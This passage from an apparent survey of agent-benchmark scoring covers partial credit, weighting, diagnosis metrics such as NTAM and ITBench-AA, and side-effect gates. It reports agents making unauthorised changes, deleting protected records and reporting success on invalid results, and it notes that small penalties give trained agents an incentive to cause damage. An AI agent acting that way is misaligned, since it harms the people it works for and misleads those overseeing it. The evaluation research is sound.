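Groups can also contain smaller groups. *Mind2Web 2* (2025), a benchmark for search agents, arranges the checks for each task in a tree. The individual checks are at the ends of the branches, and each node above them combines the scores of its children, the nodes directly below it. Every node is either critical or non-critical. A parent gets zero if any critical child fails, and otherwise gets the average score of its non-critical children.

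*PPT-EVAL* (Gandhi, Suryanarayanan and colleagues, 2026) adopted the tree for 120 PowerPoint tasks but changed the Mind2Web 2 rule because it often gave useful progress a score of zero. In one task, an agent had to add a fourth virtual processor to a slide about time-sharing. It drew the new circle in the wrong place and did not update the timing diagram. Under the Mind2Web 2 rule, this attempt would get no credit.

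In the new rule, $\bar{s}_{\text{crit}}$ and $\bar{s}_{\text{non}}$ are the average scores of a node's critical and non-critical children:

$$S_{\text{parent}} = \max\{0,\ \bar{s}_{\text{crit}} - \lambda\,(1 - \bar{s}_{\text{non}})\}, \qquad \lambda = 0.3.$$

Critical failures now lower the score in proportion, and non-critical failures together can lower it by at most 0.3. If the children are all critical or all non-critical, the parent's score is the plain average of their scores.

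If the three repair checks are critical and the ticket is not, Run C gets 1 − 0.3 = 0.7. Under the Mind2Web 2 rule it would get 0, because the ticket is the only non-critical check and the run fails it. That 0 undervalues a run that closed the leak and kept the shop running.

The new rule works less well when a critical failure makes the rest of the work worthless. Suppose an agent changes the password in both places and closes the ticket, but the service is down at the end. It scores 0.67, almost as much as Run C. Gandhi and colleagues can give partial credit for a half-edited slide with little downside, because the slide does little harm. On a live system, some checks may still need the old rule.

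### Averaging over scenarios

A benchmark's headline figure is an average over many scenarios, and there are two common ways to compute it. If an agent passes $p_j$ of the $m_j$ checks in scenario $j$, and there are $N$ scenarios, then

$$\text{mean of fractions} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\frac{p_j}{m_j}, \qquad \text{pooled fraction} = \frac{\sum_j p_j}{\sum_j m_j}.$$

The mean of fractions weights every scenario equally. In the pooled fraction, a scenario with ten checks counts five times as much as one with two, because every check has the same weight. Here are two invented agents, each attempting the same two scenarios.

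| | 2-check scenario | 10-check scenario | Mean of fractions | Pooled fraction | Completion rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | 2 passed | 4 passed | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Agent 2 | 2 passed | 0 passed | 0.50 | 0.17 | 0.50 |

Agent 2's pooled fraction is lower than its completion rate, even though the measure is supposed to add credit for unfinished work. The mean of fractions cannot fall below the completion rate, because each completed scenario contributes 1 and the others contribute at least 0.

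*When Search Agents Should Ask* (2026) calculates the fraction of checks passed on each question and averages those fractions, so that each question counts equally, however many checks it has. This is usually the better choice, since the number of checks often reflects how finely an author happened to divide the work. The pooled fraction, which is the share of all checks passed across all questions, is more useful for finding which kinds of checks agents fail.

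The difference can be small. ClawMark pooled the checks for its failure analysis and found that the seven models together passed 68.4% of them. The average of the models' weighted scores, which count each task equally, is about 67.5%.

The same choice comes up when a benchmark has scenarios from several fields. *Dual Exam* (2026) ranks agents with an index that counts every item equally, so fields with more items have more influence. Counting its four fields equally instead moved DeepSeek V4.1 Flash from sixth place to second, though GPT 6 Astra came first either way.

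### What a weight means

An unweighted fraction counts all checks equally, though they are rarely equally important. *Not All Criteria Matter* (2026), a study of how to grade language models' responses, points out that equal weights let several minor checks outweigh an essential one. In the password example, an agent that only closed the ticket would score 0.5, because the service would still be healthy, even though the leaked password would still work.

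The usual remedy is to have people who know the work set the weights. In TheAgentCompany, the task's author assigns the points, and someone else verifies that the points reflect each check's importance. *BankerToolBench* (2026), which tests agents on investment-banking work, had at least four experienced bankers agree on the checks and weights for each task.

However, even experts can mean different things by a weight. In one task from Xu and colleagues, the agent must set up a database server. It earns one point for downloading the code, three for building the program and two for getting the server to run. Building earns the most because it requires an awkward change to the settings, so the points partly measure difficulty, even though the user asked for a running server.

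Gao and colleagues weight by difficulty deliberately in InfraBench, their benchmark of infrastructure repairs. If $p_c$ is the share of all recorded attempts that pass check $c$, its weight is

$$w_c = (1 - p_c) + 0.1.$$

A check that every attempt passes has a weight of 0.1, and one that no attempt passes has a weight of 1.1. Suppose 90% of attempts pass each of the three repair checks in the password example, but only 40% close the ticket. The weights are then 0.2, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.7, and Run C's score drops to 0.46. This weighting helps separate strong agents from weak ones, but here it makes closing the ticket worth more than the whole repair. The weights also depend on which agents took part, so Gao and colleagues froze them after their first set of runs.

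A weight can also reflect how much harm a failure would do. *VibeLifeBench* (2026), a benchmark for personal assistants, gives its largest weights to checks on safety and on resistance to traps, so that an unsafe action noticeably lowers the score even if the agent passes many routine checks. All three meanings are defensible, but a score that mixes them is hard to interpret.

The choice of weights does not always affect the ranking. For *BankerToolBench*, tripling the weight of one category of checks at a time left the order of the models fairly stable, with GPT-5.4 always first. *Results and Retrospective Analysis of the CODS 2025 AssetOpsBench Challenge* (2026) found the ranking of 11 teams in a competition for industrial agents much less stable. The paper varied the balance between planning and execution and rescaled one component of the score. It compared each new ranking with the official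 one using Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. The average τ was 0.61, though the test was severe because it included weightings that ignored planning or execution entirely. Even where a ranking is stable, the scores can change a lot, as Run C's score does.

### One achievement, several checks

An author can raise or lower a score without changing the weights by splitting one check into several. Suppose the check on the service's health becomes three: the home page loads, customers can log in and the checkout works. Run A, in which the agent does nothing, now passes three of six checks, so its score rises from 0.25 to 0.5. Run B's score falls from 0.25 to 0.17, even though the agents' actions in both runs are the same as before.

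To find such overlaps, *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment* (2026) suggests imagining the list without a given check. If only the allocation of points would change, the check is redundant. The check on the service's configuration should stay, even though a healthy service must have the new password if the database accepts nothing else. It would catch an agent that changed the password only in the running service's memory.

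Another remedy is to fix the weight of each group in advance. *MBABench-2.0* (2026), which tests agents on building financial spreadsheets, has 129 checks in categories with fixed weights. Adding a check to a category splits that category's weight among more checks but doesn't change the weight of the other categories. ACF has the same advantage because each checkpoint counts equally, however many checks it contains.

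When checks overlap, one mistake can also cause many failures and greatly lower a pooled pass rate. In KNOWS, Comet failed 124 checks on the structure of documents and slides, and 84 of these failures came from a single original task, in which it produced a deck without the requested slide structure.

Dependency rules deal with cases where one check has little meaning unless another passes. Hao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Interlock*, generate practice tasks for training agents, and they use such a rule to measure partial success. If $D_i$ is the set of checks that check $i$ depends on, its credit is

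$$\tilde{c}_i = c_i \prod_{j \in D_i} \tilde{c}_j.$$

A check earns credit only if it passes and every check it depends on also earns credit. In the password example, the author could make the service health check depend on the check that the database accepts only the new password. Run A would then score 0, while Run B would keep its 0.25 and Run C its 0.75. This breaks the tie between Runs A and B, but it ranks Run B higher even though its agent took the shop down.

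The rule also penalizes early mistakes more heavily, because one failure cancels the credit for every check that depends on it. *Mr.LHDR* (2026) applies a similar rule to research agents and also reports the plain fraction, so readers can see how much credit the dependencies removed. *Benchmarking LLM Agents for Wealth-Management Workflows* (2025) works in the other direction, crediting earlier checks, such as one for reading the input files, if the final file is correct.

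### Whether equal differences mean equal progress

With any of these formulas, a rise from 0.25 to 0.5 may not represent the same amount of progress as a rise from 0.5 to 0.75. Gandhi and colleagues tested how well their scores matched human judgment. For each of 30 tasks, annotators made two to four PowerPoint files meant to show no progress (expected score 0), some progress (below 0.5), significant progress (from 0.5 to just under 1) or a perfect result (1).

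The scores put the files in roughly the right order, with a Kendall's τ of 0.77. They fell within the expected range for all the files with no progress and 89% of the perfect ones, but only 44% of those with some progress and 62% of those with significant progress. Gandhi and colleagues then corrected the faults they had found, so the final scoring is probably somewhat better. Still, the test gives more support for using the scores to rank attempts than for using them to measure how much better one attempt is than another.

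The last few failed checks can also take very different amounts of work to fix. Hao and colleagues describe a run in which Qwen3.6-27B planned vehicle charging for a campus. The plan passed 41 of 44 checks, but it supplied only 462 of the 612 kWh required for one charging demand and left existing loads out of the campus's peak. Fixing these errors could mean redesigning much of the plan, whereas Run C's agent only had to close a ticket.

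No formula can remove this problem, but publishing the results of individual checks lets readers see what is missing. Rupawalla publishes every weight in Bank-World and lists the requirements a model failed on each task it never fully passed. On an equipment-financing task, GPT-6.1 Sol earned partial credit in six of its eight runs, and five of them scored 0.93. In all six, it overwrote a review note and lost the record that the supporting documents were already attached. The requirement it failed has a weight of 0.07, and a bank that cares more about its records can recalculate the score with a higher weight.

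## Scoring a diagnosis that is close but wrong

A grader can give partial credit by counting the finished parts of a job when the job has several, but a diagnosis often has only one. The agent names the component it believes caused an outage, and the grader marks the answer right or wrong by comparing it with the component where the benchmark injected the fault. To give partial credit for a wrong answer, the grader has to measure how far the named component is from the faulty one.

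In run B of the password example, an agent changed the password in the database and stopped, and the shop went down. Suppose a second agent has to find the cause, which is the old password in the shop service's configuration. An agent that blames the shop service is almost right. One that blames the database, which is rejecting the logins, is further off, and one that blames the email server is not close at all. An exact comparison gives all three a zero.

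### Distance in a graph of the system

One of ITBench's diagnosis metrics is the share of runs in which the agent names the true root cause. Jha and colleagues argue that this exact matching cannot distinguish between agents whose answers are all wrong, so they added a distance-based metric, Normalized Topology-Aware Match (NTAM).

NTAM needs a graph of the system. The nodes are the system's parts, and the edges are connections of various types. For example, a Deployment, the Kubernetes object that describes how to run an application, owns a ReplicaSet, which keeps the right number of copies running. Four things determine the score:

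- **Distance and type of connection.** A named part earns more credit the closer it is to the true one, and the types of connection between them also count.
- **Number of connections.** A part with few connections earns more than one with many. A gateway that talks to forty services is one step from each of them, so naming it tells an engineer little. The idea comes from search engines, where a rare word says more about a document than a common one.
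- **Position in the chain.** A fault spreads from the root cause to the part that raises the alert. Finding the root cause earns more than finding a later link.
- **Length of the answer.** Naming too many or too few parts lowers the score.

Tunable parameters control how much each of these matters. Jha and colleagues scale the result from 0 to 1, where 1 is a perfect match, and apply the metric twice, once to the root cause alone and once to the whole chain.

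Their preprint describes NTAM in words but gives no formula. itbench-hub's *ITBench Evaluations*, which documents the project's grading toolkit, instead lists a simpler measure, the number of hops (steps in the graph) between the component the agent named and the nearest true root cause. The toolkit reports this closeness separately from the exact score. It can also give partial credit for reasoning if an agent missed the root cause but correctly analysed one of its symptoms.

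An invented formula can show how such scores behave. Suppose the storefront that customers see calls the shop service, which calls the database and owns its configuration. On the shortest path from a named part $p$ to the true cause, let $u(p)$ be the number of ownership links and $v(p)$ the number of call links. If $P$ is the set of parts that the agent named, the score is

$$S = \frac{1}{|P|}\,\max_{p \in P}\; 0.6^{\,u(p)} \cdot 0.3^{\,v(p)}.$$

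| Answer | Path to the configuration | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Configuration | none | 1 |
| Shop service | one ownership link | 0.6 |
| Database | one call link, one ownership link | 0.18 |
| Storefront | one call link, one ownership link | 0.18 |
| Configuration and shop service | none from the configuration | 0.5 |

An answer that names only the shop service scores higher than one that also names the true cause, although the second is clearly more useful. A smaller penalty for extra parts would reverse that order. Raising the factor for call links from 0.3 to 0.8 would increase the database's score from 0.18 to 0.48. Both changes would give the same answers different scores, so a distance-based score is hard to interpret without knowing its settings.

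### GPT-4o's score of 0.39

GPT-4o scored 0.39 on NTAM for the root cause, while it diagnosed only 13.8% of the runs exactly. If $e$ is the share of exact diagnoses, each of which scores 1, and $\bar{S}$ is the average over all runs, the wrong diagnoses must have averaged

$$\frac{\bar{S} - e}{1 - e} = \frac{0.39 - 0.138}{1 - 0.138} \approx 0.29.$$

The same calculation for the other models gives the last column below.

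| Model | Exact diagnoses | NTAM, root cause | Average of the wrong diagnoses |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 13.8% | 0.39 | 0.29 |
| Granite 3.1 8B | 3.6% | 0.16 | 0.13 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 3.1% | 0.16 | 0.13 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.0% | 0.07 | 0.06 |

GPT-4o was therefore better than the others even when it was wrong, which the exact score could not have shown. It is less clear how much better it was, because an average of 0.29 could come from many answers all a few steps off, or from some very close answers and many useless ones.

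Some of the credit may also be easy to get. The alert names a service, and in 14 of ITBench's 21 types of SRE scenario the fault spreads over three steps or fewer. An agent that only repeated the name in the alert would therefore often be fairly close, and its score would be a useful baseline to compare with the 0.39.

NTAM also scores only how well an agent locates the fault. When Jha and colleagues published the preprint, ITBench could not automatically grade an agent's explanation of what was wrong with the faulty component, so an agent that blamed the right service for the wrong reason could get full marks.

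Exact diagnoses have become much more common since then, at least on other benchmarks. *Jev-Driven SRE Diagnosis* (Su, Pial and colleagues, 2026) tested a pipeline with no language-model agent on 21 faults from SREGym-Lite, another benchmark of Kubernetes incidents. A program collects evidence from the cluster, and a decision tool called Jev chooses a likely root cause from a list of options. The pipeline passed 80 of 105 diagnoses (76.2%). With a pass rate that high, credit for near misses adds less than it did for GPT-4o.

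### ITBench-AA

Artificial Analysis and IBM's *ITBench-AA* (2026) does not score a diagnosis by its distance from the true cause. It has 59 SRE tasks, which each model attempts three times. The agent works from a snapshot of an incident rather than on a running cluster. It uses shell commands to search the snapshot's files, which include alerts, logs, measurements and a map of the application. It cannot restart a service to test a theory or break anything.

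The agent submits a list of the parts that it believes caused the incident. If $R$ is the set of true causes and $P$ the set that the agent named, the score is

$$S_{\text{AA}} = \begin{cases} |P \cap R| \,/\, |P| & \text{if } P \text{ contains all of } R, \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

An agent scores zero if it misses any true cause. Otherwise, its score is the fraction of the causes it named that are true. By contrast, an ordinary overlap score such as F1, which is $2|P \cap R| / (|P| + |R|)$ in this notation, penalizes missed causes and false ones equally.

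Suppose the shop has two independent faults. Its configuration contains the old password, and a network policy blocks the email service. Here are four possible answers.

| Answer | ITBench-AA | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Configuration, network policy | 1 | 1 |
| Configuration | 0 | 0.67 |
| Configuration, network policy, shop service, email service | 0.5 | 0.67 |
| Shop service, email service | 0 | 0 |

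F1 gives the same score to the agent that found one cause and the agent that found both but added two symptoms. ITBench-AA scores the longer list higher, which is reasonable if an engineer can quickly rule out the two symptoms. It gives the shorter list zero, which is severe because fixing the configuration would bring the shop back, and the email alert would remain to prompt a second look. Neither rule gives credit for naming the two affected services, though each is right next to a true cause.

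The rules also reward different behaviour when an agent is unsure. Suppose an incident has one true cause, and the agent has narrowed it to two equally likely parts. Under ITBench-AA's rule, naming one earns 0.5 on average and naming both always earns 0.5, so the agent gains nothing on average by hedging. Under F1, naming one also earns 0.5 on average, but naming both earns 0.67. Hedging can help on ITBench-AA if there are two true causes. An agent that is sure of one and torn between two candidates for the other earns 0.67 by naming all three, but 0.5 on average if it names the known cause and picks one candidate.

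At launch in May 2026, Claude Opus 4.7 led with 47%, ahead of GPT-5.5 with 46% and Qwen3.7 Max with 42%. Longer investigations did not produce better scores. GPT-5.5 took an average of 31 turns per task, while Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview took 83 and scored 30%. Artificial Analysis and IBM found that models that investigate too much tend to add false causes, such as other symptoms from the same period or the controller of Chaos Mesh, a program for injecting faults. An agent that names the controller alongside the expected cause gets half marks, even though the controller did literally cause the outage.

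By December 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol led Artificial Analysis' *ITBench-AA Benchmark* page with 56.2%, followed by Step 5 Preview with 55.6% and Gemini 3.8 Flash with 52.5%. GPT-6 Astra took the fewest turns, 12.9 per task, but was not among the top three.

These percentages are average scores, not completion rates. GPT-5.6 Sol must have named every true cause in at least 56.2% of its runs, because a run that misses one earns nothing. It gave a perfect answer in at most 56.2%, because each perfect answer earns a full point. Those two rates could be close together or far apart. A score of 50%, for example, could mean perfect answers in half the runs and no credit in the rest, or one true cause and one false cause named in every run.

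### Near misses in the kind of fault

An agent can also find the right place and misjudge what is wrong there. Odmark, Rubin and van der Vyver (2026), in *A measurement substrate for agentic Kubernetes operations*, give partial credit for this kind of near miss. Their framework injects a fault into a Kubernetes cluster and scores the agent's response in four parts:

$$S = 0.20\,d + 0.30\,g + 0.30\,f + 0.20\,n.$$

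Here $d$ is 1 if the agent identifies the fault in time, $f$ is 1 if the system meets every repair condition at the end, and $n$ is 1 if the agent causes no regression, meaning none of the kinds of new damage that the scenario's author listed. The agent diagnoses the fault by choosing from about 24 categories of root cause, and $g$ is 1 if it chooses the scenario's main category, 0.35 if it chooses a related one and 0 otherwise.

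The related categories exist because causes and effects overlap. In one example, the true cause is a badly set resource limit, but the agent picks the category for its effect, a service short of processor time. The agent's written explanation may still describe the mechanism correctly. Without credit for near misses, about 17% of runs with correct reasoning scored zero for diagnosis.

This is a good reason to give some credit, but 0.35 is low for an agent that understood the whole mechanism and chose the wrong label, and high for one that noticed the symptom and looked no further. Both get the same score because the rule uses only the category.

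An agent that detects the fault, repairs it and does no damage scores 0.805 in total if its diagnosis is a near miss, and 1 if it names the exact category. The difference of 0.195 is larger than the standard deviation of the total score within a scenario, which Odmark and colleagues put at 0.10 to 0.16. An author who moves a category from "related" to "main" can therefore change a run's score by more than chance usually does.

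The weights also produce a questionable tie. Among agents that detect the fault and do no damage, one that repairs it but picks an unrelated category scores 0.70, the same as one that diagnoses it exactly but repairs nothing. Most operators would rather have the repair. Odmark and colleagues also want to credit an agent that partly fixed an incident, but the repair is scored pass or fail, so such an agent earns credit only from the other three parts.

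### Distance from the lowest cost

For costs, distance can be calculated directly. In the two cost scenarios of the ITBench preprint by Jha and colleagues, the four models repaired nothing but still scored 0.92 to 0.96 for closeness to the best memory efficiency. They scored much lower on the other measures: 0.47 to 0.49 for processor cost, 0.46 to 0.51 for memory cost and 0.53 to 0.63 for processor efficiency.

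These numbers barely depend on whether a model diagnosed the problem correctly. GPT-4o found the cause in 33% of its runs, while Granite 3.1 8B and Llama 3.1 8B never did, yet the three models' scores are within 0.02 of one another on processor cost and 0.05 on memory cost. GPT-4o leads Granite in processor efficiency, 0.63 to 0.53, but GPT-4o's score has an uncertainty of 0.07.

As with memory efficiency, the scores may mostly reflect the system's state before the agents acted. If the grader divides the lowest possible cost by the actual cost, a system that costs twice the minimum scores 0.5 before an agent changes anything.

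Cost may be the wrong measure for one of the scenarios, in which an alert threshold is too low and raises false alarms. Correcting the threshold would repair the fault without saving any money. In the other scenario, a misconfigured autoscaler (the program that adds and removes copies of a service) runs too many copies, so closeness to the lowest cost does indicate how well the fault has been repaired.

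The result applies only to these two scenarios. In the ICML conference version, Jha and colleagues report that agents resolved 25.8% of the cost scenarios, excluding those about detecting anomalies.

### When a near miss helps

A diagnosis that is slightly wrong can still save an engineer a lot of time. Jha and colleagues describe a real incident in which someone trying to cut costs removed healthy machines from a cluster running Elasticsearch, a search database. Some data became unavailable, Elasticsearch failed, and seven services that needed it raised alerts. The diagnosis took an hour. An agent that blamed Elasticsearch would have been wrong about the root cause but would have sent the engineers to one system instead of seven.

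A repair may not need an exact diagnosis either. On ITBench's medium-difficulty scenarios, GPT-4o repaired the fault in 12.3% of its runs but identified the exact cause in only 7.7%. If the cleared alerts were real repairs, some of them must have followed an inexact diagnosis. On the hard scenarios, GPT-4o identified the exact cause in 5% of its runs, but no model repaired any faults.

Sometimes naming a neighbouring component is also correct. If a cable between two routers is faulty, an agent can name the port at either end. According to C and Yashwanth, in *Executable Ground Truth*, most benchmarks score an agent's description rather than its effect, so wording matters. For several kinds of link fault, netx-lab's *Benchmark Methodology* lets the grader accept the other end of the link if the network map proves that both answers refer to the same problem. This is better than partial credit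 because an engineer would make the same repair in either case.

A near miss is more dangerous when the agent acts on it. ITBench's own agent hands its diagnosis to a second agent, which uses it to plan the repair. Suppose the first agent wrongly blames the database for the shop's outage. The second agent may restore the old password there, since the logins worked before the change. The shop would come back and the alert would clear, but the leaked password would work again. If the first agent had blamed the storefront instead, the second would probably have restarted it, which would have fixed nothing but done little harm. Both wrong answers earn 0.18 under the invented formula above because both are two steps from the true cause, but that distance doesn't measure the consequences of repairing the wrong part.

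*Graph-Free Root Cause Analysis* (2026) points out that the part behaving most abnormally may not be the root cause, although some diagnostic methods rank parts on that assumption. For example, a slight delay in one service can build up into a long queue in the next. An agent that blames the service with the queue is one step away from the root cause, but adding capacity there may only hide the delay for a while.

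Credit for closeness is therefore reasonable if a person will investigate further, especially if it reflects how many places that person would still have to look. If the agent will carry out the repair, the grader can test the repair instead of guessing how useful the diagnosis was. C and Yashwanth do this in TraceRoot, where the agent edits a faulty source file and a program then tries to reproduce the original failure. Three models with reasoning switched on repaired all five incidents. Three models without it repaired one each, mostly because they never finished, and a grader that reads only reports would miss this. For the shop's outage, the test would have to try the leaked password as well as the home page. Otherwise, it would pass the agent that blamed the database.

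## Unwanted changes and half-finished work that does harm

In the password example, Run B takes the shop down but scores the same as Run A, in which the agent does nothing. Run D gets full marks despite deleting another team's account. Both results come from assumptions built into scoring by the fraction of checks passed.

### Three premises behind partial credit

The argument that a partial score tracks the value of an agent's work has three premises:

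1. Each passed check adds a fixed amount of value, whatever the results of the other checks (additivity).
2. Passing more checks never makes things worse (monotonicity).
3. Whatever the checks do not cover did not change.

Write $V$ for the value of the final state, $V_0$ for the value of a state that fails every check and $v_i$ for what check $i$ is worth. The first premise then amounts to

$$V = V_0 + \sum_i v_i c_i.$$

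The second premise is weaker if no $v_i$ is negative. It allows a check to be worth more when other checks also pass, as long as its value is never negative. Without the third premise, the check results would not determine $V$.

Suppose the author tests only the changes that the instruction asks for and doesn't check the service's health. Run B then passes one check and Run A passes none, even though Run B's shop is down, so the second premise does not hold.

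The first premise fails as well. If the agent changes the password only in the database, the service can't log in. If it changes the password only in the configuration, the service can't log in after its next restart. If it changes both, the leak is closed and the shop stays up. For the shop's manager, the values of the first two checks would have to satisfy

$$v_1 < 0, \qquad v_2 < 0, \qquad v_1 + v_2 > 0,$$

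which is impossible, so no choice of weights would make the score follow the value.

Adding the health check solves the problem here because it measures the harm directly, but Run B scores below Run A only if the health check weighs more than the database check. The benchmark designer therefore has to foresee the harm and decide how much it matters.

Run D breaks the third premise, and no change to the weights of the four checks would help.

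### Work that stops halfway

Database software can prevent half-finished work by grouping changes into transactions, which either take effect completely or not at all, a property called atomicity. *LegacyWorld* (Reintjes, Chand and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to agents that operate Windows programs, such as dental practice software, by looking at the screen and clicking. A run is acceptable if the agent completes the workflow correctly or fails without leaving unintended changes.

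They sort runs by whether the agent reported success and whether the outcome was valid. These are the results for four of their six agents on 28 workflows, with one run each and instructions written by experts:

| Agent | Valid success | Valid failure | Invalid success | Invalid failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 22 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 12 | 6 | 8 | 2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Computer Use | 2 | 24 | 0 | 2 |
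| GPT-5.4 | 1 | 27 | 0 | 0 |

In one of the invalid successes, the agent was adding a new patient. It reported success and returned a plausible record, but the insurance number in the database was 4212505 instead of 1234567890. A score based on the fraction of correct fields would be high. Yet the practice might have been better off with no record, because then it would only have to run the task again, whereas now someone has to notice the error and repair it.

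Atomicity can't replace partial credit, though. GPT-5.4 left every system in an acceptable state but completed only one workflow. Also, a failed run usually counts as valid only if the monitored state hasn't changed, so Run C, which lacks only a closed ticket, would count as invalid along with Run B.

The harm also depends on where the agent stops. *Atomix* (2026) gives the example of a travel booking in which the flight hold is refundable, the hotel reservation can be cancelled for a fee and the confirmation email cannot be taken back. An agent that stops after holding the flight does little damage. An agent that sends the confirmation and then fails to book the hotel misleads the traveller, yet it might earn the same partial score.

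### The closed-world rule

A closed-world rule addresses the third premise. It counts every change as a side effect unless the task requires the change or the author has explicitly decided to ignore it, so the author no longer has to foresee each kind of damage.

Agent-Diff, the benchmark of office tasks by Pysklo and colleagues, applies this rule to the state diff. Let $\text{clean}$ be 1 if every change in the diff either matches an assertion or affects only ignored fields, and 0 otherwise. For one task with $m$ assertions, the fraction of credit is

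$$S_{\text{gate}} = \text{clean} \cdot \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} c_i.$$

The factor $\text{clean}$ is a gate: a single side effect sets the score to zero, however much of the task the agent completed.

Run D scores 0 because its diff includes an account deletion that no assertion covers. Run B also scores 0 because the service went down, which no assertion requires. Run A keeps its 0.25 because its empty diff has no side effects, and Run C keeps its 0.75. Runs A and B were tied before the gate was applied, but Run A, which changed nothing, now scores higher.

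Agents can still earn substantial partial credit under this rule. Without documentation, Grok 4.1 Fast scored 74.9 out of 100 on Agent-Diff but fully passed only 52% of the tasks, so many of its unfinished runs probably had no side effects.

*Claw-Eval* (2026) also uses a gate, but it lists forbidden actions instead of forbidding everything the task doesn't require. Of its 300 tasks, 86 have such rules, with 125 rules in all. A rule might forbid emailing an unauthorised recipient. A program compares the rules with the recorded actions, and one match sets the score to zero. This approach is less likely to penalise harmless extras, but it would catch Run D only if the task's author had thought to forbid deleting other accounts.

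### A gate or a penalty

A benchmark can instead subtract a fixed penalty $p$ for each side effect. If a run has $u$ of them, its score is

$$S_{\text{pen}} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} c_i - p\,u.$$

Runs B and D have one side effect each.

| Run | Fraction of checks | Gate | Penalty of 0.25 | Penalty of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: nothing | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| B: database only | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | −0.75 |
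| C: ticket left open | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| D: account deleted | 1 | 0 | 0.75 | 0 |

With a penalty of 0.25, deleting another team's account lowers the score as much as forgetting to close a ticket. With any smaller penalty, Run D scores higher than Run C. The penalty must exceed 0.75 to put Run D below Run A. In the Kubernetes framework of Odmark and colleagues, avoiding new damage accounts for only 0.20 of the score.

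A small penalty also creates a bad incentive if developers train agents on the score. An agent gains by damaging something whenever the shortcut lets it pass enough extra checks to outweigh the penalty. Under a gate, no number of extra checks can make up for the damage. But a gate also gives the agent no reason to limit the damage once it has begun, because deleting one account gets the same score as deleting fifty. A penalty for each deleted account would distinguish these cases, though it would count an abandoned test account the same as the payroll system's account.

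*Claw-Eval* deliberately treats minor and severe violations alike, on the grounds that an agent that takes a forbidden irreversible action is "not partially deployable". This is a good argument about irreversible actions, but the gate also applies to violations that are easy to reverse. The benchmark records the type of each violation, so others can later scale the penalty by severity.

*Auditing Agent Harness Safety* (2026) has a less strict version, which multiplies the task score by the average rate of compliance with limits on tools, resources and information flow. Suppose Run D always complied with the limits on tools and information flow, and complied with the limits on resources half of the time. If all three count equally, its score is 0.83, still higher than Run C's.

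*ClawsBench* (Li, Choe and colleagues, 2026) has 24 safety tasks, set in copies of services such as Gmail and Slack and scored from −1 to 1. An agent that does nothing gets zero, and irreversible harmful actions lower the score below that. The gate doesn't always rank doing nothing above doing harm, because an idle run and a destructive one both score zero if no check passes at the start.

### Harmless extras and unauthorised changes

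A closed-world gate is only as good as its list of permitted changes. Suppose the agent in Run C also adds a comment to the ticket listing the services it restarted. Most teams would welcome the comment, but no assertion requires it, so the run scores zero. The author could set the grader to ignore comments, but then the grader would also ignore a comment that contains the new password.

*Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) examines how often agents make changes that nobody authorised while they carry out ordinary requests. It uses SABENCH, a benchmark of 201 tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets. If $W$ is the set of changes an agent successfully made, the unauthorised ones are

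$$U = W \setminus (A_{\text{explicit}} \cup A_{\text{implicit}}).$$

$A_{\text{explicit}}$ contains the changes that the task authorises. The only bookkeeping change in $A_{\text{implicit}}$ is marking a message as read, which the agent may do if it also does something else with the message, such as replying. If a request is ambiguous, $A_{\text{explicit}}$ is empty. For example, if a user asks the agent to forward Alice's "Q3 Plan" email and Alice has sent two with that subject, the agent should ask which one the user means before it sends anything.

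The grader takes $W$ from the action log. It tests separately whether the agent reached the goal by replaying the changes on the starting state. Because it uses the log, it can also detect a change that the agent made and later reversed, which comparing two snapshots would miss.

The tasks contain four kinds of trap: ambiguous requests, similar-looking targets, changes that affect other people, and related records that invite extra work. Eleven models attempted each task once, for a total of 2,211 runs. They made unauthorised changes in 15.2% of all runs and in 12.8% of the runs that met the goal.

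The second figure overstates the problem for finished work because the ambiguous tasks have no goal conditions, so every run on them counts as having met the goal. On the other 156 tasks, the share was still 4.1%, or about one successful run in 25, with a 95% interval of 2.2% to 6.4%.

On those 156 tasks, agents made unauthorised changes in 60 of the 1,477 runs that met the goal (4%) and in 85 of the 239 that did not (36%). In some of the runs that failed, the change was itself the failure, as when an agent replied to the wrong email. Even so, the difference is relevant to partial credit, which matters most for runs that do not meet the goal.

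Models with similar success rates differed widely in how often they made unauthorised changes. DeepSeek V3.2 met the goal in 87.6% of runs and GPT-5.4 in 88.1%, but DeepSeek made unauthorised changes in 23.9% of runs and GPT-5.4 in 7.5%. Both models are several releases old.

Some of the extra changes look harmless. In one task, a client complains by email about a technical fault, and the user asks the agent to reply. Four of the eleven models also commented on the linked support ticket, which SABENCH counts as unauthorised. Three reviewers who did not know the grader's verdicts assessed 106 changes. They reached a clear majority on 78 and agreed with the grader on 72 of those. In the other six, the grader had flagged a change that the reviewers considered authorised. They reached no clear majority on the remaining 28 changes, so more than a quarter of the sample was open to dispute.

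Counting only changes visible outside the workspace, such as emails to customers, lowers the overall rate from 15.2% to 7.6%, but the large differences between models remain.

### What decides the damage to a database

SABENCH measures whether a change was authorised, not how much harm it did. In *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database*, Kaya, Bozoğlan and Gündoğdu (2026) measure actual losses and try to reverse them. They created a fictional shop with production data and a staging area for tests. Every fiftieth record in each production data set is a "canary", a planted record marked as under legal hold.

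After each trial, a program compares the database with its earlier state and looks for canaries that are missing or altered without good reason. The main outcome is permanent loss, meaning canaries that are still missing or wrong after an attempt to recover them with the database's own tools.

In the first part of the study, a script rather than an AI reproduced up to 22 typical mistakes, such as deleting a table, on four relational databases. Without a backup, none of the four could undo a mistake once it had taken effect. With the minimum backup that each vendor documents, Kaya and colleagues recovered every canary. This was an easy test because nobody had legitimately changed the data after the backups were made.

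In the second part, six small open-weight models worked on nine database systems in 9,468 trials. The tasks included clearing out the staging area and freeing disk space. Several factors decided the damage:

- **What the system can undo by default.** Cassandra saves a snapshot before it empties or deletes a table. With unrestricted access, the four main models lost canaries in 62 of 432 Cassandra trials, and recovery brought all of them back. On SQLite, which has no such feature, 67 of 432 trials ended in permanent loss.
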